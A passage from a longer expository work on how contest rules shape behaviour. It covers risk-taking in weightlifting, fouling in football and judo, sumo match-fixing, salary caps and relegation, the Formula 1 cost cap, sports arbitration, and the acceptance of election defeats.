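Weightlifting data show the risk an athlete chooses separately from the result. Each lifter has three attempts at each of two lifts and announces a weight before every attempt. Only the best successful lift of each kind counts. A heavier weight brings a higher score if the lift succeeds, but the lifter is more likely to fail and gain nothing.

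Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used records of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the same athlete at different points in the same competition, so lasting differences in strength cannot explain their results.

Lifters announced about 1.8 kg more when they were in sixth place than when they were leading. That is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next, but little more than 1% of a typical lift. A simpler method gives about 0.9 kg, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The extra weight shrank below sixth place and disappeared from about 17th, so lifters took the most risk when they were behind but could still catch up.

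The estimates also rise more between third and fourth place than between most neighbouring positions. Only the first three win medals, so a lifter in fourth has much to gain from a heavier lift and little to lose.

Athletes were at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. Genakos and Pagliero think that leaders perform worse under pressure, since it seems unlikely that they try less hard when they are winning.

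The weightlifting data give stronger support than the simulated AI race did to the theory that laggards gamble. But a failed lift mainly loses the lifter points, so the data do not show whether athletes would take the same gamble if others might get hurt.

### Fouls when a win is worth more

Football leagues used to award two points for a win and one for a draw. By 1995 nearly all of them had raised a win to three points, hoping for more attacking play. The change doubled both the gain from turning a draw into a win and the loss from letting a win become a draw, from one point to two. The leading team therefore had more reason to stop its opponents by any means available.

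Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared how teams' behaviour changed in the league with how the same teams' behaviour changed in a competition whose incentives had stayed the same, to control for any general shift in how those teams played. They found that under the new rule teams attacked more but also committed substantially more sabotage, and the overall number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead became more conservative.

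Other work on Spanish football has reached similar findings. Dawson reports in a *Book Review* (2014) that Palacios-Huerta's later book on football and economics found significantly more fouls and yellow cards after the change. Palacios-Huerta also co-wrote the original paper, so this is not independent confirmation. A separate 2010 study by Julio del Corral and colleagues also found that stronger incentives led to more fouls and cards. Varela-Quintana, del Corral and Prieto-Rodriguez describe theoretical and empirical support for the idea that the rule makes home teams in particular more defensive.

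Fouls also depend on the score. In *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, a study of European football, teams received the most yellow cards when one side led by a single goal. Favourites that were losing badly increased their fouling more than losing underdogs did. The study controls for match stage and team quality, but cards also depend on what referees choose to punish.

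### Fouls when the first one is free

The football rule raised the value of winning, whereas a judo rule change reduced the punishment for fouling. Judo fighters receive minor penalties for illegal grips, stalling or leaving the contest area, among other things. Until 2009, a fighter's first minor penalty gave the opponent the lowest score, called a koka. The second replaced it with a higher score, and a fourth penalty lost the fighter the match. In 2009 the International Judo Federation abolished the koka, and the first penalty became a warning that gave the opponent no score.

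*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012), which shares its main title with the football study, compared all 1,422 fights at the World Championships of 2007 and 2009.

| Measure | 2007: first penalty costs a score | 2009: first penalty is free |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no penalty | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with two or more penalties | 10% | 30.3% |
| Average penalties per fighter | 0.46 | 0.99 |
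| Average time to first penalty, if any | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights decided by penalties | 10.6% | 17.3% |

Penalties had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so the jump did not continue an earlier trend. Weaker fighters committed more fouls, and stronger opponents suffered more of them.

The rise in second and later penalties is harder to explain, because their effect on the score had not changed. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters used up their first penalty early, since it no longer gave the opponent a score, and then fouled again when they got into trouble. Referees may also have punished minor offences more readily once the first penalty did not affect the score, in which case the increase would overstate the change in fighters' behaviour. The comparison also covers only one championship under each rule.

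Both football and judo had referees throughout. Their presence did not stop sabotage from rising when it paid more or cost less.

### Losing on purpose in sumo

A top-level sumo wrestler fights 15 bouts in each of six tournaments a year. He moves up the rankings if he wins at least eight and down if he wins fewer. Duggan and Levitt (2002) calculated in *Winning Isn't Everything* that the eighth win is worth about 11 places, compared with about three for an ordinary win.

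This difference makes a trade possible. Suppose two equally good wrestlers meet on the last day, one with seven wins and the other with eight. If they fight honestly, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the wrestler with eight wins agrees to lose, he gives up an average of 1.5 places (half of three), and his opponent gains an average of 5.5 (half of 11). At $3,000 a place, he gives up about $4,500 a year and his opponent gains about $16,500.

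Duggan and Levitt examined more than 32,000 sumo bouts held between 1989 and 2000. They found that 12.2% of wrestlers finished with seven wins and 26.0% with eight. If every bout were an even contest, each share would be 19.6%. Wrestlers who entered the last day needing one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If rigging explains the whole excess, about half of those bouts were fixed.

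Wrestlers who needed a win and got it did about 7 points worse than expected the next time they met the same opponent. By the meeting after that, results were back to normal. Wrestlers who needed a win and lost showed no such dip. Wrestlers may also try harder when they need a win, but that does not explain the later dip, which looks like the repayment of a favour.

Former wrestlers had also publicly accused 29 colleagues of fixing bouts and said 14 others refused to. When two of the accused met and one needed the win, his win rate was 26 percentage points higher than usual. Bouts involving the wrestlers named as honest showed no significant increase. The effect disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was reporting on match fixing, and when the opponent was competing for a prize and so had more to lose.

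### How repetition helps cheats

No court would enforce a promise to lose a sumo bout, so a wrestler who throws one must trust his opponent to return the favor. Trusting him is easier if they will meet again, because a wrestler who failed to return it would find it harder to arrange the next deal. In the data, 74% of pairs who met when one needed a win met again within a year. Axelrod's result about cooperation rests on the same reasoning, but here the cooperation cheats the audience and the wrestlers who compete honestly for the same places.

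In the example above, an ordinary win at the next meeting would only just make up for the deliberate loss. Duggan and Levitt estimate that wrestlers returned roughly two-thirds of the extra wins they received, which is too few to fully compensate the opponents who lost on purpose. They suspect that cash made up the rest, but have no direct evidence of this.

The sumo data support only some predictions about repetition. If the prospect of future meetings sustains the fixing, pairs who meet often should fix more matches. Duggan and Levitt reported this pattern in a draft published in 2000, but in the 2002 version the number of meetings in the previous year had no significant effect. Wrestlers close to retirement should also find it harder to make deals. They did win slightly less often when they needed to, but the difference was not significant. However, a five-year veteran was about 4 percentage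 points more likely than a newcomer to win when he needed to, which fits the idea that wrestlers need time to build a reputation for keeping promises.

Collusion may also depend on relationships between groups. Wrestlers live and train in "stables", and Duggan and Levitt found that for some pairs of stables, wrestlers from either one won unusually often against the other when they needed a win. Two wrestlers who rarely met could therefore still trust each other if their stables dealt with each other regularly. This could explain why the number of individual meetings made so little difference.

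Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, repeated Duggan and Levitt's analysis with 390,000 bouts from 1988 to 2012, including the lower divisions. They reproduced the main result for the years in the original study, but found much less rigging in the top divisions after 2000. Among trainees, for whom their model implies little reason to rig bouts, they found no rigging in any period.

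In 2011, police investigating illegal betting found text messages that proved some wrestlers had fixed bouts. After the sumo association punished those involved, Hori and Iwamoto could no longer detect rigging. The wrestlers still met repeatedly, so repetition alone does not produce collusion when cheats expect to be caught. But this evidence covers only eight tournaments, too few to rule out a small amount of rigging.

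Collusion can also make a contest look safer. In Hori and Iwamoto's model, one reason wrestlers agree on a result is to avoid being injured in a real fight. A fixed bout may therefore involve less violence and wasted effort than an honest one. But the result is false, and the people who lose out and would object don't know about the deal.

### Thresholds inside a season

Splitting a rivalry into many rounds does not spread the stake evenly among them. A sumo tournament has 15 bouts, but a wrestler's promotion may depend on the last. The excess of wins grew as that bout approached, from nothing detectable on the 11th day to about 5 points on the 12th, 11 on the 13th, 15 on the 14th and 25 on the 15th.

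Nichol, Solomon and Kawai (2024) attribute match-fixing in sumo largely to the promotion rules rather than to betting, which is mostly illegal in Japan.

In *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012) found more accidents in the play-off races that NASCAR added at the end of its season, in which the leading drivers compete for the title while the others race alongside them. In the races leading up to the play-offs, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than the gap in points. Accumulated rivalries or tired crews could also contribute to the play-off accidents, since those races always come late in the season.

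According to the management scholar Henrich Greve, a 2018 study of Formula One by Henning Piezunka and colleagues found that drivers of similar age collided especially often when they had similar status. They also collided more when they were high in the standings and the season was near its end.

Organisers could make such thresholds less steep. If the eighth win in sumo were worth three places like any other, the wrestler who needed it would gain 1.5 places on average from a fixed bout and his opponent would lose 1.5. The two would then have no joint gain from fixing the bout, unless one of them valued a place more highly. Football leagues could return to two points for a win, although this might reduce attacking play.

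Contest organisers cannot remove all thresholds and still name a champion, because at some point one result must separate first from second. A clear winner is one of the four features that might make rivalry safe, but it also creates some of the pressure to cheat. *Behavioral Responses to Sporting Contest Design* (2026), a review of the field, warns that poorly designed contests may encourage unethical behaviour or fail to reward the best competitor.

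Competitors do not always misbehave when one result matters more than the next. Prize gaps had no overall effect on caution laps, and the extra weight that trailing lifters attempted was small. Researchers also tend to study sports where they already suspect a problem. Still, some drivers, footballers and wrestlers drove dangerously or cheated when a particular result was worth enough, even though they all had another season ahead of them.

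## How sports leagues limit spending and settle disputes

In 1969 a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. His teammate Don Awrey told the press that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said, but he kept playing without one. Another player said it was foolish to play without a helmet, that he did so because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. The economist Schelling (1973) used these remarks in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* to explain why people may want a rule that forbids what each of them chooses to do.

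### Why contestants vote for limits

A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which helps his team. When no one wears a helmet, these advantages cancel out and the players are left with only the extra danger.

Suppose each of ten players gains 3 by leaving his helmet off, loses 2 through the added risk of injury, and reduces the other nine players' combined payoff by 3. Each player is better off by 1 without a helmet, whatever the others do. But if nobody wears one, each ends up with −2, compared with 0 if everybody does.

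Schelling asks how many people must hold back before they benefit from it, even if the rest carry on as before. In this example the answer is five. Five players who wear helmets end up with about −1.7 each, which is better than −2. The five who don't wear them end up with about −0.3, so each helmeted player is still tempted to leave the group. Schelling also notes that if enough whaling ships hunt without limit, no number of other whalers will gain by holding back.

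In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory, but only for new players, and the last player without one retired in 1997. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favour such a rule in secret ballots, but it gives no figures. It argues more broadly that the rules people support can reveal more about what they value than their individual choices do.

The economist Robert Frank uses the term "positional arms race" for a contest in which the reward depends on rank, so everyone's extra effort cancels out. He calls an agreement to limit the effort "positional arms control". In *Challenging the Myth*, a study of American college sport, Frank (2004) illustrates how such contests escalate with an auction for a $20 bill in which the two highest bidders both pay. Someone who has bid $19.50 and is then outbid will lose $19.50 by stopping, but only 50 cents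 by bidding $20.50 and winning. The psychologist Max Bazerman ran this auction almost 200 times with business students. The top two bids never totaled less than $39, and in one auction they totaled $407.

Frank argues that if every university halved its spending on sport, just as many teams would finish in the top 20 and spectators would enjoy the games as much. Rosen and Sanderson (2000), in *Labor Markets in Professional Sports*, agree that athletes can train too much because only so many can win, but they think the training is partly worthwhile because spectators also pay to see skill. Nobody had worked out how to measure the excess. They also find it hard to say where to set the limit. Sports authorities ban some drugs but allow altitude training and private coaches, which also put pressure on rivals to do the same.

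### A league needs its losers

Monopoly is the ideal position for an ordinary firm, but a sports firm needs successful competitors (Wikiwand, *Joe Louis vs. Max Schmeling*). A boxer with no opponents, for example, has nothing to sell. Neale (1964), in *The Peculiar Economics of Professional Sports*, named this the Louis–Schmelling paradox, after the heavyweights Joe Louis and Max Schmeling. A rich club therefore has a selfish reason to keep its rivals in business, which the winner of a lawsuit or a war usually lacks.

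Neale's argument doesn't require the rivals to be equal. Humphreys and Zhou (2015), in *The Louis–Schmelling Paradox and the League Standing Effect Reconsidered*, tested the further claim that contestants need similarly able opponents to earn large revenues. They found little support for it compared with other influences on spectators, such as wanting the home side to win. Keeping clubs solvent may be a better argument for leagues' restrictions than keeping matches close, the reason leagues often give.

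A league could solve the problem by owning all its clubs and allocating the players itself. Rosen and Sanderson think spectators would then suspect it of fixing results. Most leagues instead let separate owners compete for players but limit that competition with rules.

### Caps, shared revenue and drafts

A salary cap limits each club's total player pay. Revenue sharing transfers part of each club's income to the others. In a reverse-order draft, the previous season's worst club picks first from the new players. Szymanski compares how leagues in North America and Europe use all three.

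A small example shows how they interact. Two clubs compete under Tullock's formula, so each club's share of wins equals its share of total spending on players. Revenue is proportional to wins, and winning every match would bring the larger club 100 and the smaller one 50. Each owner maximizes profit. The cap and the minimum payroll in the table are both 12.

| League rules | Payrolls, larger and smaller club | Larger club's share of wins | Profits, larger and smaller club |
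|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 22 and 11 | 67% | 44 and 6 |
| Each club gives the other a fifth of its revenue | 12.1 and 3.5 | 78% | 52 and 21 |
| Salary cap | 12 and 12 | 50% | 38 and 13 |
| Revenue sharing and salary cap | 12 and 3.5 | 77% | 52 and 21 |
| Revenue sharing, salary cap and minimum payroll | 12 and 12 | 50% | 33 and 18 |

Revenue sharing more than triples the smaller club's profit but makes the matches less even. The smaller club receives a fifth of the larger club's revenue, which falls when the smaller club wins. The smaller club's stake in winning drops from 50 to 20, while the larger club's drops only from 100 to 70. The smaller club then prefers to spend less on players and rely on its share of the larger club's revenue.

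A salary cap makes matches more even when used alone. Combined with revenue sharing, it does almost nothing, because the smaller club no longer wants to spend up to the cap. Adding a minimum payroll restores the competitive balance. Rosen and Sanderson observe that leagues with caps usually set minimum pay too, which discourages weak clubs from free-riding. Dietl, Lang and Rathke conclude from a fuller model that the effects on profits, pay and competitive balance depend on how a league combines revenue sharing with caps and minimums.

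The results also depend on what owners want. Vrooman (2016) compares leagues of profit-seeking owners with leagues of "sportsmen" who care only about winning. Suppose sportsmen own the two clubs, which have fixed incomes of 100 and 50 and spend everything on players. If each club gives a fifth of its income to the other, their budgets become 90 and 60. The larger club's share of wins then falls from 67% to 60%, so in this case revenue sharing improves the balance.

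The salary cap in the table reduces total pay from 33 to 24. Che and Gale's cap raised spending, but in a contest where the higher spender always won. The table's cap also lowers the larger club's profit by 6, so both the players and the richest owner have reasons to oppose it. Rosen and Sanderson note that caps, drafts and revenue sharing shift income from players to owners. North American basketball adopted a payroll cap in the 1980s, and American football did so in 1993. When baseball's owners tried to impose one in 1994, the players went on strike, and the two sides eventually settled for a tax on high payrolls.

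An agreement to limit competition can therefore also be a cartel. Frank complains that American antitrust authorities too often treat such agreements only as cartels. Several elite universities had agreed to reserve financial aid for the students who needed it most, which stopped them from bidding for the strongest applicants. The Justice Department sued, and the agreement ended. Frank would judge each agreement by whether it reduces the harm from competition without losing the benefits. This test is sensible but leaves a court a lot to decide.

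Drafts have other weaknesses. If clubs can trade players freely and bargaining costs nothing, players end up at the clubs where they are worth most, whoever first held their rights, so the draft affects who collects the money but not who wins. Drafts also reward losing. Since 1985, the National Basketball Association has used a lottery for its first picks so that finishing last does not guarantee the best new player.

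### Relegation and the cost of finishing last

Rosen and Sanderson write that salary caps, drafts and revenue sharing all "punish success", while European relegation "punishes failure". They do not say which is better, but the two systems affect the stake differently.

In a closed North American league, the worst club plays in the same league the next year. A European club that finishes near the bottom drops to a lower division with much smaller television income. Suppose it earns 100 a year in the top division and 30 in the second. Each year, a top-division club has a 15% chance of relegation and a relegated club has a 25% chance of promotion. With a discount factor of 0.9, the difference between staying up and going down is

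70 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.15 − 0.25)) = 152

The stake is more than twice the annual gap in income, because a relegated club may take years to return. If it could never return, and clubs that stayed up could never be relegated, the stake would be 700. Promotion therefore does much to keep the contest bounded, but a club near the bottom still has a strong reason to spend money it doesn't have.

Clubs face a similar threshold near the top of their national league. Those that finish above it qualify for the Champions League, which now shares out roughly €2.5 billion a year among 36 clubs. They can spend the money on players who help them qualify again, so one season's success carries over to the next.

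Some clubs respond by gambling on promotion. In the late 2010s, the clubs in England's second division together paid more in wages than their combined revenue. They were competing for three promotion places, each worth well over £100 million, and most were bound to miss out. Their owners covered the losses, and clubs without a willing owner risked insolvency.

UEFA, which governs European football, now lets clubs in its competitions spend at most 70% of their income on their squads. The rule protects clubs from financial ruin, but a club with ten times the income can still spend ten times as much. The same spending cap for every club would be hard to apply because the clubs have very different incomes, play in many countries and compete for players with clubs outside UEFA's competitions.

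### The Formula 1 cost cap

Formula 1, a world motor-racing championship in which teams design their own cars, set the same spending limit for teams with very unequal resources. The largest used to spend more than $400 million a year. The FIA, the sport's governing body, introduced a cap of $145 million in 2021, which fell to $140 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2023, before adjustments for inflation and extra races. The cap covers most of the cost of designing, building and running the cars, but not engines, marketing, or the pay of drivers and the three other highest-paid employees.

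Each team submits accounts after the season, and an FIA unit checks them. If a team exceeds the cap by less than 5%, the possible penalties range from a reprimand to the loss of championship points. If it exceeds the cap by 5% or more, it must lose points in the teams' championship.

In 2021, the system's first year, Red Bull reported costs of £114.3 million, below its limit of £118.0 million. The auditors found that it had wrongly left out or adjusted £5.6 million, which put it £1.9 million, or 1.6%, over the limit. About three-quarters of that excess came from a tax credit that the FIA said Red Bull could have claimed with correct accounting. The FIA found no evidence of bad faith. In October 2022 Red Bull accepted a fine of $7 million and a 10% cut in its aerodynamic testing for a year.

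The fine was roughly three times the overspend, which would deter a team that cared only about money. But Red Bull's Max Verstappen kept the 2021 title, which he had won by eight points, and the ruling came more than ten months after the season ended. By then he and the team had also won the 2022 championships. Nobody can say whether the extra spending affected the result. The case did show that auditors could examine a winning team's accounts, and that the team would accept the penalty and keep racing.

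The evidence on whether the cap made racing closer is mixed.

| Season | Team with most wins | Its share of races won | Margin between the top two drivers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Mercedes | 71% | 87 |
| 2020 | Mercedes | 76% | 124 |
| 2021, first year of the cap | Red Bull | 50% | 8 |
| 2022 | Red Bull | 77% | 146 |
| 2023 | Red Bull | 95% | 290 |
| 2024 | Red Bull | 38% | 63 |
| 2025 | McLaren | 58% | 2 |

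The two most one-sided seasons in the table and the three closest all took place under the cap. The 2021 season is weak evidence of the cap's effect, because the teams mostly raced cars developed from the previous year's. New design rules in 2022 gave Red Bull an advantage that its rivals took two years to erase. Formula 1 also gives weaker teams more aerodynamic testing, and cars tend to converge when the design rules stay the same. The cap's effect cannot be separated from these others because there is no comparable championship without a cap.

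The cap also does not remove the advantages that teams bought before 2021. A rich team kept its wind tunnel, its factory and its engineers' knowledge. Limiting new spending stops such a team from extending its lead through money alone, but it also makes it harder for a poorer rival to catch up by spending more.

### A disputed finish

The 2021 Formula 1 season also ended in a dispute over who had won. Verstappen and Lewis Hamilton of Mercedes were level on points before the last race, in Abu Dhabi. Hamilton was leading comfortably when another driver crashed five laps from the end. Officials sent out a safety car, which all the cars must follow slowly without overtaking. Verstappen fitted new tyres during the interruption, while Hamilton stayed out on old ones.

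Five cars that were a lap behind separated the two contenders. The race director, Michael Masi, first kept them in place and then let only those five pass the safety car. He also restarted the race one lap earlier than the usual procedure seemed to require. That left one lap of racing, in which Verstappen overtook Hamilton and won the title.

Mercedes protested. The stewards ruled that the race director had overriding authority over the safety car and rejected the protest. Mercedes said it intended to appeal, but withdrew four days later after the FIA promised an inquiry. The inquiry found that Masi had acted in good faith but made a human error, and that the result stood. The FIA had already replaced him as race director, and it rewrote the rule to say that all lapped cars must pass.

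Mercedes had a plausible case, but there was no good remedy. Officials could not rerun the last lap under the same conditions, and cancelling it would have taken the title from a driver who had broken no rule. The FIA chose a final result over a correct procedure and lost credibility. Mercedes could accept this partly because another championship began three months later.

### Where sports judges get their authority

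Referees can settle a match because the organisers base the official result on their decisions. A player who walks off in protest loses the match, and the referee doesn't need any power outside the stadium. Disputes over bans, eligibility and transfers last longer, so contestants need a body to settle them away from the field.

The International Olympic Committee created the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, in 1984. Its authority comes from the rules of sports federations, which require athletes and clubs to take disputes there. Athletes accept those rules by entering a competition. A 1958 treaty helps winning parties enforce arbitration awards in national courts. A losing party can appeal to Switzerland's highest court, but only on narrow grounds.

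The early CAS depended heavily on the Olympic committee for money and appointments. In 1993 the Swiss court upheld one of its awards but pointed out these links, and the following year a separate council took over the tribunal. Athletes who want to compete internationally still cannot choose another tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in a 2018 case brought by the speed skater Claudia Pechstein, and held that arbitration which athletes cannot refuse must provide the guarantees of a fair hearing.

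In 2025, two European courts further limited the finality of CAS awards. On 10 July, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in the case of Caster Semenya, a South African runner and double Olympic champion. The athletics federation's rules required her to lower her natural testosterone to compete in certain women's events, and both the CAS and the Swiss court had rejected her challenge. The European court found that the Swiss court had not examined her case rigorously enough. It did not decide whether the testosterone rules were lawful, and they stayed in force.

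On 1 August, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case of RFC Seraing, a Belgian club. Seraing had sold an investment fund a share in the future transfer value of some players, which FIFA, the world football federation, prohibits. FIFA fined the club and banned it from signing players. The CAS and then the Swiss court upheld the penalties. The EU judges held that courts in member states must be able to review such awards for compatibility with the basic rules of EU law, and need not treat them as final.

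Both rulings respond to the same weakness, which is that federations can make athletes accept a judge because they control access to the main competitions. That control is why outside courts want to supervise the judge. Closer review may make the losers more willing to accept CAS decisions, but it will also slow some disputes, and courts in different countries may give a federation different answers.

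### Leaving for another contest

A league's limits and referees bind only the teams that belong to it. Frank describes how the Ivy League, a group of American universities, stopped its football teams from practising in spring so that students would have more time for their studies. But its teams kept losing to universities outside the league that did practise in spring. Angry former students complained, and the league dropped the rule. Like Schelling's whalers, its members could not restrain the outsiders they competed against.

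In April 2021, twelve of Europe's richest football clubs announced a Super League in which fifteen founding clubs would have had permanent places and five more would have qualified each season. The founders wanted to escape the risk of missing the Champions League. They would have had less to lose each season because most other clubs would have had no chance to replace them.

UEFA and FIFA threatened to ban the clubs and their players. English supporters protested, and the British government promised to block the plan. All six English clubs withdrew within about two days. They later paid a combined £22 million and agreed that each club would be fined £25 million and lose 30 points if it tried again.

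The threat of a ban later lost some of its legal force. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that FIFA and UEFA had abused their power by requiring prior approval for new competitions without clear and fair criteria. The English clubs still did not rejoin the project. Supporters' anger, the clubs' ties to their national leagues and the penalties they had accepted all remained, though it is hard to say which mattered most.

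The Enhanced Games allowed athletes to take drugs that other sports ban. Its organisers planned the first edition for Las Vegas in May 2026, with swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. They offered $250,000 for winning an event and $1 million for beating the world record in the 50-metre freestyle or the 100-metre sprint. A gold medal at the swimming world championships was worth $20,000. In a time trial in February 2025, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 metres two hundredths of a second faster than the official record and collected the $1 million.

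The swimming federation responded in June 2025 with a rule that lets it exclude anyone who competes in, coaches at or supports such events. The organisers sued it and other sports bodies for up to $800 million, but an American judge dismissed the case that November. An athlete near retirement loses little from a ban compared with the prizes on offer. A young swimmer with several Olympics ahead has much more to lose, so the prospect of future competitions helps the established sport keep its younger athletes.

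Exclusion is less effective when a rival can pay contestants for everything they give up. LIV Golf, financed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, began in 2022 and signed several leading golfers, some reportedly for more than $100 million. The PGA Tour, the main American circuit, suspended them. It also raised the prize money at its leading tournaments to $20 million starting in 2023, which increased the stakes for the golfers who had stayed.

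## Elections, pitched battles and naval treaties

Rivals for power or territory largely have to enforce the limits of their contest themselves. A sports league can expel a member that rejects a result, but nobody can do that to a government that loses an election and refuses to leave, because it commands the police and the army. States at war have no higher authority either.

### How rare peaceful handovers have been

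Przeworski examined about 3,000 elections since 1788 and found that, until recently, governments seldom lost, and those that lost often stayed in office. The first peaceful handover between parties took place in the United States in 1801. By 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had one.

The first handover of power is the hardest because the outgoing rulers cannot know whether the opposition will let them compete again or imprison them. Przeworski told a Polish communist reformer that the regime would lose a competitive election. The reformer replied that winning or losing mattered less than "what we would lose".

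Once one government has stepped down, its rivals have some evidence that they can safely do the same. On average, countries held nine elections before their first handover, 3.4 more before the second and 2.3 more before the third. Some still abandoned elections later, as Chile did in 1973 after five handovers. Przeworski estimates that this danger disappears after between five and nine handovers. The number depends on whether one counts Italy in 1922, where the parties had arranged the handovers among themselves, and the countries that Germany invaded in 1940.

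Przeworski thinks that countries acquire the habit of changing governments peacefully. But the risk that a country abandons elections would also fall over successive handovers if no country learned anything. Suppose half of all countries never abandon elections, and each of the others has a 40% chance of abandoning them between one handover and the next. At the start, 20% of all countries abandon elections before the next handover. After six handovers, most of the fragile countries have already done so, and the rate among the remaining countries is below 2%. This sorting is hard to separate from learning in the historical record, and both may be at work.

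### What goes with a long-lived democracy

In figures from the 1990s, Przeworski calculates the expected life of different kinds of democracy as the inverse of their yearly risk of collapse. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Kind of democracy | Expected life | Risk of collapse in any year |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person under $1,000 | about 8 years | about 12.5% |
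| Income per person $1,001 to $2,000 | 18 years | 5.6% |
| Income per person above $6,055 | None had ever fallen | None observed |
| Presidential | 21 years | 4.8% |
| Parliamentary | 72 years | 1.4% |

Income mattered more than anything else to whether a democracy survived. The $6,055 line is the income of Argentina in 1976, the richest democracy to have fallen at the time. Since then, only Thailand has lost its democracy at a slightly higher income, Przeworski said in an interview with Gultasli, *Professor Przeworski*. Losers in a rich country may have more to lose from a fight, and in the coin-toss model this makes them more willing to accept defeat.

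Democracies were also more likely to survive when parties had a real chance of alternating in power. They fell more often when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years.

Presidential democracies were less durable whatever else Przeworski controlled for. He suspects this is because presidents rarely lose. Two out of three who were allowed to run again won, and most of those who were not re-elected left because of term limits. A term limit guarantees a new president, but one who may come from the same party, so it does less for the opposition than a winnable election would.

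Przeworski also told Gultasli that coups against democracies have almost disappeared since about 2000, with Thailand the one exception. The main threat now comes from elected governments that keep holding elections while taking control of the courts and the media. Each victory makes the next one easier, but such governments have still lost elections in Poland and Hungary.

### What losing voters think

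PRIO's *Losers' Consent* summarizes a 2005 book by the political scientist Christopher Anderson and four co-authors about voters on the losing side of elections. The book compares 18 old democracies with 15 post-communist countries, using surveys from 1999 and 2000. Losers supported the political system less than winners did on every measure, and the difference was larger in the new democracies, where voters had less experience of losing. Voters for the former ruling communist parties were less attached to democracy than others, but they trusted parliament at least as much, perhaps because their parties could still fight for their cause there.

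The gap has since grown. Dawson (2026), in *The development of the winner-loser gap*, combined 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies and counted as winners the people who had voted for a party in government. In 1995, winners were 5.5 percentage points more satisfied than losers with how democracy worked in their country, and by 2024 the difference was 10.3 points. On average, winners' satisfaction hardly changed while losers' fell.

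Dawson attributes about 27% of the growth to weakening democratic institutions, and finds no clear effect of polarisation. A weaker court or press lets the winner take more, so a loser has good reason to be less satisfied. The estimate relies on democracy ratings from V-Dem, a research project, and Przeworski told Gultasli that he doesn't much trust them. Dawson's method also assumes that nothing else drove both the growth and the weakening of institutions.

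Dissatisfied losers may still accept the rules. Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?*, used surveys taken after 35 elections in 30 countries. On a five-point scale, winners were 0.33 points more satisfied with democracy than losers, or 0.19 after adjusting for the size of the party they had voted for. The researchers also compared views on whether the majority's will should override minority rights and whether a strong leader who bends the rules is a good thing. The adjusted gap between winners and losers was only 0.06 points on each question. Among people who strongly disliked the other parties, the gap in satisfaction was much wider, but the gaps on the other two questions were not.

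These results are only partly reassuring. Neither question was about whether a defeated candidate should concede, and the decision to reject a result usually begins with politicians, whose views may differ from those of their voters.

### A refusal in an old democracy

A losing candidate or party rejected the outcome of almost one in five elections between 2020 and 2024, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy. Some of these rejections were justified. Latinoamérica 21 cites Venezuela's 2024 presidential election as a case of clear fraud. *Challenge or Consent?* (2016), a study of 66 countries in 2012 and 2013, found that losers accepted defeat more often in richer countries and when elections were free and fair.

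Even a long-dominant party may leave office quietly. In Botswana, President Mokgweetsi Masisi's party had governed since independence in 1966, but he conceded defeat in 2024 before officials had confirmed the results (Brown and Treadwell 2025, *Gracious Losers Are a Win for Democracy*).

The United States had changed its ruling party far more than nine times when Donald Trump lost the 2020 presidential election and claimed fraud. On 6 January 2021 his supporters stormed the Capitol while Congress counted the electoral votes. Judges, including some he had appointed, had already rejected nearly all of his side's lawsuits, and Republican officials in several states had certified his defeat. His vice-president, Mike Pence, refused to discard electoral votes. Congress resumed the count that night, and Joe Biden took office two weeks later.

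No single institution could have reversed the result of the 2020 US election, so Trump's side would have had to win over several at once. In Ecuador, by contrast, three people could once each plausibly claim to be president, and the Supreme Court refused to decide between them. Przeworski describes that case in *How Democracy Works* and argues there that people obey a court that rules against them if they expect it to rule for them in a future case.

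Refusing to accept an election defeat may do damage even when it doesn't change the result. Good Authority, a political science site, warned in 2023 that if one party tries to overturn an election, its opponents may expect it to rig later ones, and so have less reason to accept defeat themselves. But it also noted circumstantial evidence of a reaction against election denial in Arizona and Michigan. Bright Line Watch's *Concessions and non-concessions in the 2020 and 2022 elections for Congress* counted 47 defeated major-party candidates who refused to concede in 2020 and 18 in 2022.

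Trump won the presidency back in 2024, and Kamala Harris conceded the next day. On his first day in office he pardoned most of those convicted over the attack on the Capitol. The recurring election gave Trump a second chance after his 2020 loss, as it should, but winning it also let him cancel the penalties for breaking the rules. Przeworski told Gultasli that democracy is "truly in danger" in the United States, but that he sees no such general threat in similar countries. If Przeworski is right, a democracy can still be in danger after nine handovers of power.

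### Battles as verdicts

In December 1740 Frederick the Great of Prussia invaded Silesia, an Austrian province. His army won at Mollwitz in 1741 and at Chotusitz in 1742, and that year Maria Theresa of Austria ceded most of the province to him.

The legal scholar James Whitman argues in *The Verdict of Battle* (2012) that from the early eighteenth century to the mid-nineteenth, European rulers accepted a day's fighting as a legitimate way to settle a dispute. His publisher's description, quoted by Legal History Blog (2012), compares a pitched battle to a trial with a lawful verdict. An army won by forcing its opponent off the field. It did not have to destroy the other army or ravage the country, because the diplomats would take the victory into account when negotiating the peace.

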